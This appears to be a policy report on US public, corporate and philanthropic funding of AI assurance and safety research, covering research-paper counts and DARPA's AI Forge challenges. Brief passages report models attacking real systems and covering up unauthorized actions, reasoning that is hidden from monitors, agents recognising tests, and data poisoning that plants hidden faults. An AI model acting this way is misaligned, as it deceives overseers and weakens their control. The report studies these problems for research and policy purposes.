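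NIST's $56 million covers one year and the $5 billion pledge covers a whole programme, so the direct ratio of about 1.1% overstates the gap. If the Energy Department spent the money evenly over five years, NIST's AI budget would be 5.6% of the yearly amount. Over ten years it would be about 11%. The gap is large in every case. Before the pledge, Congress had already given the Energy Department $150 million for one part of the mission, cleaning and organising scientific data for AI. That is nearly three times NIST's annual AI budget.

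The two sums also fund different work, since the mission is meant to speed up science. It may still produce some assurance research, because a laboratory that lets a model choose its next experiment has good reason to study when the model fails.

### What companies disclose

Figures for companies are much less complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a $1.5 million university award from AI Forge, the DARPA programme, would cover 625 researcher-days, or about three months of AI use by ten OpenAI researchers.

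This comparison makes the award look smaller than it is. AI Forge pays for computing separately, so a university team can spend the $1.5 million on people and other costs. The comparison also uses the list prices OpenAI charges customers, and running its own models presumably costs the company less. The figure covers OpenAI's researchers in general, so it is weak evidence of what the company spends on safety research. It does show that a company can give each researcher an amount of AI that few university grants could cover.

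A company could disclose its safety effort as money, staff or computing power. Computing power is the most informative measure for frontier models, because experiments on large models need a lot of it and research teams compete with customers for the same chips. OpenAI made the best-known commitment of this kind in 2023, when it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years.

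The 20% pledge was less generous than it sounds, because it was a share of a fixed amount of computing power and the company kept buying more chips. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold in two years, and 20% of the original amount is then 1.25% of the total. A pledge of 20% of each year's computing power would have been far larger.

For a current share, the best available number is an assumption. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies where a company should find more computing for safety. In Gan's model the company divides all its computing between three uses:

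*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

Here *x* is the share for making models more capable (initially 50%), *s* is the share for safety research (5%) and *i* is the share for serving customers (45%). Gan bases the scenario on a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, so the 5% doesn't measure any company's actual share for safety research.

Suppose the company doubles its safety share to 10% of its computing. It could take the extra five points from customers, who would lose a ninth of the computing that serves them, or from capability research, whose share would fall from 50% to 45%. Gan assumes that the pace of research is proportional to the square root of its computing, so capability research would slow by only about 5% (√0.9 ≈ 0.95).

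However, slower research also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free once development is finished. The delay would hurt them a lot if they could use those chips at once. In the baseline case, taking extra computing for safety from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research only if customers would end up with more than 63.5% of the company's computing after development finishes.

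Gan then tests a policy that moves extra computing from customers to safety research and uses more of it early. Using it early helps because knowledge gained at the start protects everything that follows. Over an 18-month period of rapid progress, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of services. The modelled chance that humans permanently lose control of AI falls from 75% to 51%. If it starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These results depend on judgements about risk that Gan put into the model, so they are not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The model also includes only one company and represents its rivals with a deadline. It is more useful for showing who would give something up for extra safety research, and how much.

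The paper's only figure from a company's books is that at least 73% of one frontier lab's spending on computing in 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Using those accounts, Gan finds that capability research is the cheaper source of extra computing for safety, even if customers could use all the chips it frees. But the 73% includes everything from training new models to internal use, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about safety's share.

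A company that spent $1.12 billion on computing and devoted 5% of it to safety would spend as much on safety computing as NIST spends on all its AI work, before paying any researchers. The largest developers spend many times more on computing, so their safety research would cost less than NIST's AI work only if it used a tiny share of that computing. The companies therefore almost certainly spend more than NIST. Spending figures cannot show how much of the companies' research would help anyone judge another company's model.

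Gan cites a 2024 paper in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of the federal total for FY2025 would be about $1.4 billion, or 25 times NIST's AI budget. On Gan's starting assumptions, companies would also fall far short, since safety gets 5 of the 55 points that go to research of either kind, or about 9%.

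### Philanthropic money

Philanthropies spend less than governments or companies, but a much larger share of their money goes directly to AI safety research. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a US funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced plans to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months. Schmidt Sciences, the research funder of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, committed $10 million to the science of AI safety around the same time.

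Neither figure is an annual total, and not all AI safety grants pay for assurance. The amounts are still large compared with the government's most specialised spending. Open Philanthropy's single round was nearly four times CAISI's current annual budget, but only about 1% of federal spending on AI research. How important philanthropy looks therefore depends on whether it is compared with assurance research or with AI research in general.

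### Why dividing one total by another misleads

It is hard to calculate the ratio of public assurance spending to company spending. The most obvious obstacle is that assurance has no separate budget line, and better labels would only partly solve this because the same work can serve two purposes. A company that reduces false alarms from its sepsis model improves both the product and the evidence that hospitals can rely on it. If it spent $100 million on such work, it could defensibly report all of it or none of it as safety research.

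Safety and capabilities research overlap more for frontier models. Legitimate safety research can also make a model more capable, as Gan notes, so a regulator watching how a company uses its chips would struggle to tell the two apart. Anthropic has described its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. A company run this way may have no fixed safety budget to disclose, but it could still report afterwards how much computing its safety teams had used.

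Government spending is also hard to classify. An accountant could count the US health department's spending on AI imaging tools as medicine, AI development or assurance. If the government used the narrowest definition of assurance and companies used the broadest, the comparison would exaggerate the companies' lead.

Some defence and intelligence spending is also hidden. The National Science and Technology Council lists the National Security Agency and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, as participants in federal computing research, but its budget tables have no line for either. Both have reasons to study how AI systems fail under attack. The tables do show $324 million for AI at DARPA in FY2025, but they don't separate research on making AI dependable from research on making it more powerful. Total public spending on assurance is therefore probably higher than any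 estimate from open budgets, and nobody outside government can say by how much.

Budgets also count money at different stages. A request is what the president proposes, an appropriation is what Congress provides, and an obligation is what an agency has committed to spend. In FY2026, Congress appropriated $1,249 million for NIST's main research account, but NIST expected to commit $1,332 million, mostly because it had $81 million left over from the year before, which is more than its AI budget. Companies may buy chips in one year and use them for several, so counting purchases and counting use would give different figures for the same research.

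The same amount of money buys different research at a university than at a company. A university can hire several doctoral students for what a frontier developer pays one senior researcher, but the developer's researcher can study the inner workings of a model that no grant would let the students see. For projects that need such access, more public money may achieve little unless a company agrees to open its model. A few million dollars could achieve much more in projects that don't need it, such as developing better statistics for hospital tests.

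## What do AI companies choose to study?

AI companies rarely disclose what they spend on safety, but researchers have counted the papers they publish. Judging by these papers, companies concentrate on making models behave as intended and on testing them before release. They publish much less about what models do once people are using them. Universities also publish little about this, and Anthropic has published a good deal more on it since the main counts ended.

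### An early map of company safety research

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only technical research on developing models that are unlikely to cause large accidents or help people do large-scale harm. They put each paper in the one category that fitted it best.

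| Research area | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 |
| Interpretability | Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep models working on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
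| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to acquire resources and influence | 3 |
| Honesty | Get models to report accurately what they know and how they reason | 3 |
| Safety by design | Invent kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build a simple model with a known fault, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it | 1 |
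| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 |
| Control | Prevent harm even if a model works against its developer | 0 |

Economic theory would predict the large number of papers on human feedback, since the technique makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass the company. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour established techniques in this category over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner.

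Companies' interest in interpretability is harder to explain, since few customers notice progress in it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability research helps companies hire good researchers, prepares them for laws that require explanations, and may eventually help them build better models. But Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so the total may reflect one company's choices more than commercial incentives in general.

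They predicted that companies would continue to neglect three areas:

- Multi-agent safety, because it is often unclear whose system caused the harm.
- Model organisms, because a deliberately deceptive model makes for alarming headlines, and because a company that has demonstrated a danger may find it harder to defend itself against a negligence claim.
- Safety by design, because it would take a long time to pay off and the resulting systems might be less capable at first.

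The zero for multi-agent safety is misleading, however. Google DeepMind had a team working on how AI agents interact, and its researchers had helped develop *Melting Pot*, a set of tests for cooperation between agents. The search missed this work for reasons such as a first author from another institution or a title without the right keywords. Delaney and colleagues also corrected a coding error that had left relevant papers out of an earlier version of the study.

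Even when companies study a problem heavily, they may not study it well. Companies have strong reasons to develop safety evaluations, because regulators increasingly ask for the results, but a company that designs its own test also has a reason to make it easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and philanthropies should consider funding evaluation research regardless of how much of it companies do.

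### Counting research on AI in use

Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out research on reducing risks from systems that companies had already released. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) included it in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* because they wanted to know how much companies contribute to post-deployment research, which studies how AI systems behave once in use and how they affect people and institutions.

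Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They found most of the papers in OpenAlex, an open database of research, by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". They added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's, so they probably undercounted Meta's papers.

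To find the safety research, they first kept papers containing words such as "risk", "bias" or "testing". They then used an OpenAI model to check, from each title and abstract, whether the paper was about safety or reliability, and to assign it to one of eight categories. This left 1,178 papers.

Many of these papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. After this adjustment, the universities had 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies had 1,527. About one in six of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with one in eight of the papers from universities.

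The companies concentrate their safety research in two of the eight categories, both of which have grown quickly. These are alignment (getting models to act in line with human intentions and values) and testing and evaluation. Research on bias comes mostly from universities. Companies have consistently given low priority to policy and post-deployment risks, and Strauss and colleagues found little research on the safety of AI agents even though companies were already selling them. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderating or filtering content, which many AI products depend on.

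Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers, not just those about safety, for keywords on eight topics that matter once a product is in use. The table shows their counts and the rates calculated from them to account for the universities' larger output.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
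| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All eight topics | 217 | 67 | 61 | 44 |

The best-known result, in the bottom row, is that only 4% of the companies' papers covered any of these topics. The universities' share was only 6%, so the companies and universities are much closer to each other than either is to the level Strauss and colleagues think is needed.

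The breakdown by topic is more informative about incentives than the total. Relative to their output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities, as one would expect, since inaccuracy puts off business customers. Companies wrote about misinformation, which mostly hurts people who aren't customers, only about a third as often as universities did. Excluding accuracy, the shares fall to about 3% for companies and 5% for universities. Some counts are tiny. The apparent tie on persuasion, flattery and addiction, for example, depends on six company papers.

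### What the 4% figure means

The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which aren't about safety. Strauss and colleagues belong to the AI Disclosures Project, which campaigns for companies to reveal more about their products. The project's summary of the study, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), wrongly puts 96% of corporate "safety" output in pre-release areas such as alignment and benchmarking.

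The published tables give the percentage of papers on each topic that count as safety research, from 18% for finance to 94% for copyright, but only for companies and universities combined. If those percentages hold for each group separately, a rough estimate is that 12% of the companies' safety papers covered one of the eight topics, compared with 19% of the universities'.

The keyword search also measures a paper's topic, not whether anyone studied a product in use. A paper on reducing made-up facts before release counts. A study of patients who ask a chatbot for advice might not count as medical, because the search looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician". The sample would have excluded the four-site test of the sepsis model, because that model predicts a risk and doesn't generate anything.

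Strauss and colleagues also asked two AI models which of the testing and evaluation papers dealt substantively with systems in use. The share ranged from 15% to 35% and was roughly the same for companies and universities, though the models left many papers unclassified. Post-deployment research is therefore probably less rare than the 4% figure suggests, but it is still a minority of what companies publish.

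### Citations give companies more weight

The companies publish fewer papers than the universities, but their papers are cited more. They had 119,845 citations in total, an average of 78 per paper, compared with 78,858 for the universities, an average of 22. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Even in medicine, the companies' 9 papers had more citations than the universities' 53.

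A few papers can dominate such citation totals. OpenAI's recorded total of 17,709 omits the citations of its 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. That paper has about 13,000 citations, which would raise the total by almost three-quarters.

Citations are therefore a poor measure of how much effort a company puts into a subject, but better evidence of whose work other researchers build on. If academics follow companies into alignment and testing, the whole field may neglect subjects that companies don't study much.

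### Profit and conviction

Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations for the companies' choices. The first is commercial, since records of how people use a product may reveal bias or manipulation, and a company that studies them publicly gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. The second is the influence of people who worry mainly about future AI systems causing a catastrophe. They tend to see the model itself as the source of danger, so they study it more than the product built around it.

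The paper counts can't show whether companies study alignment for commercial reasons or because of their staff's values, since the research appeals both to people who want a better chatbot and to people who fear losing control of a future system. Delaney and colleagues left staff values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell which kinds of research those values would lead to. They noted that all three companies' founders were partly motivated by reducing large-scale risks from AI, and that companies may become more profit-driven as the sums at stake grow. These motives matter to a public funder because research that depends on the convictions of a few people may stop when they leave.

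### Company priorities in 2026

Both counts are old for this field, and companies' own pages have more recent information. Anthropic's *Research* page lists how many posts each of its teams has published.

| Anthropic team | Posts |
|---|---|
| Alignment | 50 |
| Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of models' abilities | 39 |
| Interpretability | 35 |
| Societal Impacts | 30 |
| Engineering | 30 |
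| Economics | 28 |
| Science | 20 |

Alignment is still the largest category, but Societal Impacts and Economics, which study how AI affects people, businesses and economies, account for 58 of the 232 posts, or 25%. That share isn't directly comparable with the 4%, because a post may be much less substantial than a paper and many of these posts aren't about risks. Still, it suggests that Anthropic now publishes far more about AI in use than one would expect from the older counts.

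Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page features a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and their hopes and fears about it. Few universities could recruit on that scale. However, the study covers users' opinions and doesn't measure whether the product harms them. The page also features research on how autonomously AI agents work in practice and a dataset for outside researchers studying how people use Claude. The dataset partly addresses one of Strauss and colleagues' main complaints, that outsiders can't see how people use AI products, although Anthropic still decides what goes into it.

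Anthropic has also published more about its own models' misbehaviour than Delaney and colleagues' reasoning about legal risk would suggest. Its *Alignment* page leads with a report on unintended actions that Claude took during testing and internal use, followed by an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents. One reason may be that a company can't easily conceal an incident that has affected someone outside it. Some of Anthropic's other work is closer to conventional computer security, such as a project on its *Frontier Red Team* page that uses AI to make formal verification of software practical on a larger scale.

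Interpretability research has changed the most. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. The team now focuses mainly on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what models have started to do. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. A model's written reasoning is also becoming less dependable for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to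 monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team is therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. This is close to what Delaney and colleagues called control, an area where they had found no company papers but expected more.

Google DeepMind made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team there moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now picks practical safety problems that it is well placed to solve and measures its progress with experiments. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that one influence on his thinking was published research by Anthropic, a rival company, on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

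Two leading teams have now moved away from the distant goal of a complete account of how a neural network works, towards results they can use soon. This shift is consistent with either a desire for quicker returns or sincere alarm about their models. In either case, industry has become less likely to pay for work on the original goal. That strengthens the argument for public funding, but the researchers who know the problem best have also become less optimistic about it, so the expected benefit may have fallen.

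Companies have also begun to use AI for some of their safety research. In 2023, for example, OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations of what individual neurons do in GPT-2, an older model. Delaney and colleagues expected AI to assist with far more safety research over time, and thought companies were especially well placed to use it because they can use their best models before anyone else. If AI makes safety research cheap, companies will probably do much more of it, particularly on problems where they can easily measure success. Progress might then be slower on harms that nobody yet knows how to measure, including many of AI's effects on people.

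### What papers leave out

Companies have several reasons not to publish. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, so publishing it could help competitors. Publishing a defence against attacks may help attackers get around it, so Delaney and colleagues think companies do more robustness research than their papers suggest. Some researchers also don't want to spend time writing a paper.

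Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023. Strauss and colleagues link the drop to a *Financial Times* report that the company was holding back research to stay competitive, and to its growing responsibility for Google's Gemini products. Output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no such products to protect, so secrecy probably isn't the whole explanation.

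A company's research can differ from both its papers and its practice, as happened at OpenAI in 2025. After the company updated its GPT-4o model, users complained that it flattered them and agreed with whatever they said. In a review quoted by the AI Disclosures Project, OpenAI said that it had research under way on related problems such as emotional reliance but had not yet made it part of its release process. A count of papers could have missed this research, and a full list of OpenAI's projects would have given the false impression that the research was protecting users.

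Counting papers also leaves out their cost. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research that involves human participants. One interviewee said a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had designed a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI but had to abandon it after losing a grant. A funder that split its money equally between these two kinds of work would get 300 computational papers for every study of people, and a count of those papers would wrongly suggest that it had almost no interest in studying people.

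### Universities have fashions too

The university papers aren't a neutral record of what society needs. In Bo and colleagues' survey, researchers in every discipline said they wanted to do more research with human participants than they do. They rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money. Technical researchers valued these studies less than social researchers did and collaborated less across disciplines.

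Several interviewees described pressure from their supervisors. One doctoral student's adviser wanted only to improve scores on standard tests, so the student planned to include other questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee had a colleague who ran large studies of people but wanted to go back to building automated tests, because those produce a good result in a few months. Universities reward quick, quantitative papers even without a profit motive, which may help explain why they published only slightly more than companies on the eight topics that Strauss and colleagues searched for.

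When Bo and colleagues asked interviewees about the influence of companies, several doubted that company research was neutral or rigorous. A manager at a non-profit pointed out that companies have a business reason to make their models look robust, and worried that people believe the results because they assume companies employ the best scientists. The manager's organisation funds student fellowships at universities instead, partly because universities have ethics boards to review studies of people. But interviewees valued the companies' talent and their data on how people use AI, and one thought companies doing risky research should behave more like academics.

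These views come from a small and unrepresentative group. About 71% of those surveyed worked at universities, only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, and people who volunteered for an interview were probably already interested in human research. The interviews are good evidence that some academics distrust company research, but they do little to show that the research is unsound.

Companies also influence universities by funding their work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examines the funding of about 49,800 AI papers. Papers funded by large technology companies have become less prominent at the main AI conferences, but their influence on later research has grown. They also increasingly cite one another, even though the number of papers without such funding has grown faster. Strauss and colleagues instead classified papers by where the authors work,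 so a Stanford paper funded by Google would count as purely academic.

AI companies may influence research even more through data than through money. Researchers who study AI products depend for their data on the industry that their findings might lead governments to regulate. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that this is not the case in most sciences of global importance. A university team that wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier can recruit volunteers at considerable expense, or it can ask the company for records of real conversations. If the company refuses, the missing study looks like a gap in the university's research, even though the company's refusal helped to cause it.

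## What do United States research agencies fund?

US research agencies fund work on many of the same subjects as AI companies, including interpretability and adversarial robustness, but often for different users. The most complete current example is AI Forge, which pays university teams to work on problems that military and intelligence agencies have with AI. It grew out of White House priorities from 2025, but the White House has since shifted its attention toward using AI for science.

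### Two White House memos

Every year the White House sends agencies a memo on research priorities to guide their budget requests. In the FY2027 memo, it gave assurance a prominent place and asked for fundamental research on "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" and on their robustness, resilience and security. Controllability and steerability both concern how well people can direct and correct a system. The White House also wanted better ways to measure how reliable and accurate AI is.

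The FY2028 memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), is quite different. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, sent it to agencies in July 2026. They devote its AI section to the Genesis Mission, the effort to speed up research with AI, and they mention neither interpretability nor robustness. The table compares the requests in the two memos' AI sections.

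| | FY2027 memo | FY2028 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose of AI research | Better AI systems, with science among several applications | Faster scientific discovery |
| Interpretability and control | An area of fundamental research | Absent |
| Robustness and security of AI | An area of fundamental research | Absent |
| Evaluation of AI | An additional priority | Absent |
| Scientific data for training AI | An additional priority | A main priority |
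| Industry's role | No rule specific to AI | Agencies should favour work that industry is unlikely to do |

The new rule about industry makes the omission of assurance surprising. Kratsios and Vought argue, much like Nelson in 1959, that the government has an advantage over companies in research whose payoffs are "long-horizon, broadly distributed, and difficult to realize privately". They also want any agency that plans to spend much more on later-stage development to explain why the work wouldn't happen without federal support (a test of additionality). A general method for predicting whether a model will work in a new hospital would fit both criteria well. But they apply this reasoning to AI for science, where they recommend shared datasets and models trained on scientific data.

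Some assurance research could still fit under other headings. The memo's priorities in mathematics include uncertainty quantification, the study of how confident to be in a prediction. One aim of its robotics mission is machines that operate reliably in the real world.

Using AI for science also creates its own assurance problems. Kratsios and Vought want automated laboratories in which AI systems propose hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results, and someone will have to check whether the results are right. Agencies have started to fund some of this work. *UTA selected for landmark DOE AI initiative* (Lopez, 2026) describes a Genesis Mission project involving the University of Texas at Arlington that aims to ensure AI can be trusted in the country's most advanced research facilities. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* list of national challenges also includes understanding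 software for national security, though that may be more about software in general than about AI.

The memo's advice on how to pay for research could make neglected problems harder to fund. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to favour projects that companies, philanthropies, states or foreign partners also help fund. They also want prizes to attract at least $3 of private money for every federal dollar. This would let the federal budget support more research, but a company is unlikely to pay three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem with no commercial payoff, though a philanthropy that already cared about the problem might.

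Another of their proposals would suit assurance much better. They ask agencies to draw up "gap maps", which compare the research an agency funds with the unsolved problems in its field, and then to direct money towards the most important neglected problems. An accurate gap map of AI research would almost certainly include some assurance problems.

The memos are guidance, and including a subject in one doesn't guarantee it funding. The administration's FY2027 budget request came after the memo that favoured interpretability, yet it would cut funding for NSF's AI research while increasing NIST's. Leaving a subject out doesn't necessarily end its funding either. Kratsios and Vought left assurance out of their FY2028 memo, but no programme has yet lost money as a result, since FY2028 doesn't begin until October 2027. AI Forge added a new assurance area after they sent the memo.

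### How AI Forge began

A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists urged the White House science office and NSF to name AI assurance and security as research priorities, including in the administration's forthcoming AI Action Plan. The plan, released in July 2025, called for a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, which became AI Forge. DARPA was to lead the programme in collaboration with CAISI and NSF.

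In January 2026 the programme held a workshop with eight frontier developers, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA did not name the developers, but said the participants agreed on the main problems. On 1 June it published these problems as 15 research challenges and promised to update them every six months.

On the same day, DARPA issued a request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), asking US universities what they could contribute. Each university had three weeks to submit one response of up to eight pages. Universities had to rank the three research areas by interest and describe their computing facilities, their links with defence companies and how fast they could sign a contract.

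The nearly 130 responses DARPA received show that it won't struggle to find applicants. DARPA also presents them as proof of an urgent national demand for the programme, but they are better evidence that universities want the money, since an eight-page reply takes little work for a chance at a large grant.

### The first 15 challenges

DARPA divided the challenges equally among interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. These are the ones on interpretability and robustness, in plainer language than DARPA's.

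| Area | Problem | What researchers would try to do |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes inside a model | Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and predict how they will behave under stress |
| Interpretability | Failures that build up slowly | Trace a failure to its cause after many steps, without seeing inside the model |
| Interpretability | Explanations on a large scale | Generate explanations automatically for different users, and check that they are true |
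| Interpretability | AI agents | Explain why an agent took a whole series of actions |
| Interpretability | AI scientists | Judge scientific results from AI that knows more than the human experts |
| Robustness | Corrupted training data | Limit the harm from malicious data that nobody has found |
| Robustness | Attackers who adapt | Keep defences working while an attacker, possibly another AI, probes for weaknesses |
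| Robustness | Groups of agents | Keep a group working after an attacker has taken over some of its members |
| Robustness | Models that learn during use | Let a model learn from new data without letting an attacker mislead it |
| Robustness | Common tests | Measure robustness well enough to support decisions about certification |

The five control challenges are about getting AI systems to do what people intend, and noticing and correcting them when they don't. They cover a system's life from training to use. One of them is mainly about evaluation. Its goal is to develop tests that predict how well an AI agent will perform on a real mission, because agents can do well on today's tests by recognising them as tests.

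DARPA wants interpretability research to produce explanations for people who have to use a system and answer for what it does, which is a more practical goal than a scientific account of how neural networks work. Suppose an AI agent manages fuel deliveries for several weeks and then leaves a base without fuel. The cause may be a small error on the second day that affected every later decision. A developer could look inside the model, but an agency that rents the model from a company may see only its inputs and outputs. The challenge on slow failures is for an agency in that position.

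DARPA warns that a model can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision, and that people may then trust the model more than if it had given no explanation. DARPA therefore wants researchers to build a way to verify the explanations alongside the system that writes them.

In its work on adversarial robustness, DARPA assumes that nobody will be able to guarantee the integrity of training data taken from the internet, and that a few malicious files can be enough to plant a hidden fault. It therefore aims to build models that can tolerate some bad data, and tests that reveal the fault even when nobody can find its source.

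Some of the challenges reflect military needs that other users don't share. DARPA holds that the benefits of letting a model learn continuously outweigh the risks, because periodic retraining is often too slow when threats change quickly. A hospital would probably decide the opposite, because its local test of a sepsis model would soon be out of date if the model changed every night. It could still use some of the resulting methods, such as ways to tell an ordinary change in the incoming data from a harmful one.

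### From an abstract to a project

Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the competition, and a company called GovSignals operates the website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out the process, which works roughly like this:

1. Riverside Research sends the call for proposals to universities that have joined the AI Forge forum.
2. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge.
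3. A Governing Council chooses which teams to invite to a pitch day.
4. The council picks the winners after the pitches, and Riverside Research negotiates contracts with them.
5. The winners have 12 months to do the research and then demonstrate their results to the council.

The limit of one abstract per university spreads the opportunity widely, since Carnegie Mellon and the University of Central Arkansas can each submit one. But a large computer science department with five good ideas can submit only one of them, and the university's administrators, who have to endorse the submission, may be poor judges of which is best. Researchers can partly get around the limit by joining another university's team. Four of the six universities in Strauss and colleagues' count of AI papers are on the forum's list of members, but Stanford and the University of Washington are not.

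DARPA originally expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million, or sometimes more, but in the first cycle it capped them at $1.5 million, including salaries and the university's overheads. It anticipates "several" awards a year. If it makes six at the cap, AI Forge would spend about $9 million a year on university projects before computing costs, roughly a sixth of what NIST has for all its AI work. That could help a few research groups a great deal, but it couldn't support a whole field.

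A project's main researcher must spend at least 20% of their time on it. The main researcher and any co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, but other foreign researchers can take part if the government approves them. National laboratories are not eligible. Companies can join a university's team if Riverside Research approves.

Computing doesn't count towards the $1.5 million. Applicants estimate how much cloud computing or how many model credits they need, and there is no fixed ceiling for a project. This removes one of the biggest disadvantages of working at a university, but it may not remove another, the lack of access to the internal workings of the best models. Credits normally let a researcher send questions to a model and read the answers, which is enough to study slow failures but not enough for the challenge on causes inside a model. Unless a company grants further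 access, researchers would have to study models whose developers have released the weights, and their findings might not apply to more capable ones.

Winners are supposed to publish their work under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and adapt it, including commercially. Open publication suits methods that companies would struggle to profit from. It also lets outsiders check the methods, although attackers can study them too.

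In late August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The first cycle has since closed, but DARPA doesn't seem to have announced any winners. Because projects run for 12 months, final results from the first cycle are unlikely before the second half of 2027. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, so it will probably revise them twice before it knows whether any of the first projects worked.

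### The second cycle

The programme's second list, from autumn 2026, is shorter and broader. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows nine challenges in four areas, one of which is new.

| Area | Challenges | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2 | Can people detect a developing failure in time, find its cause and correct it? |
| Control | 3 | Can people keep authority over AI agents as goals change and AI becomes more capable? |
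| Adversarial robustness | 2 | Can a system keep working as attackers adapt, and recover after an attack? |
| AI assurance | 2 | Can people verify difficult results and justify trusting a system as conditions change? |

The new assurance area has two challenges, one of which was under interpretability on the first list. That challenge is to verify scientific results from AI systems that have more knowledge than human experts. It fits better under assurance, since a chemist can test whether a proposed catalyst works without knowing how the model produced it.

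The other challenge is to maintain "defensible mission assurance over time". The first list already included tests that would support an assurance case before anyone used a system. The new challenge adds the question of whether that case still holds months later. Hospitals have the same problem with sepsis models, but a military system may change faster because its suppliers update the model, commanders give it new tasks and an enemy adapts to it.

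Recovery also gets more attention than before. The first list focused on preventing successful attacks, while one of the two new robustness challenges is to keep AI secure and available through a successful attack or other disruption. The challenge titles no longer mention corrupted training data, models that learn during use or common tests of robustness, although the broader challenges may cover them.

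The reduction from 15 challenges to nine may simply make the programme easier to run. DARPA makes only a handful of awards a year, so it could not have funded a project on each of the original 15 in one cycle. Broader challenges give universities more freedom to propose their own approaches, but they make it harder to tell afterwards whether anyone has solved the problem.

### Other assurance programmes

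DARPA also funds assurance research outside AI Forge, and three of its programmes take very different approaches:

- AIQ, short for Artificial Intelligence Quantified, looks for mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can and can't do. Today's tests mostly show how a system did on the examples in the test.
- CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software reaches conclusions through explicit logical steps. The hope is that people will be able to check how the combined system reached an answer.
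- SABER is building a team of specialists who attack AI systems meant for the battlefield, to find out how they would hold up against a real enemy.

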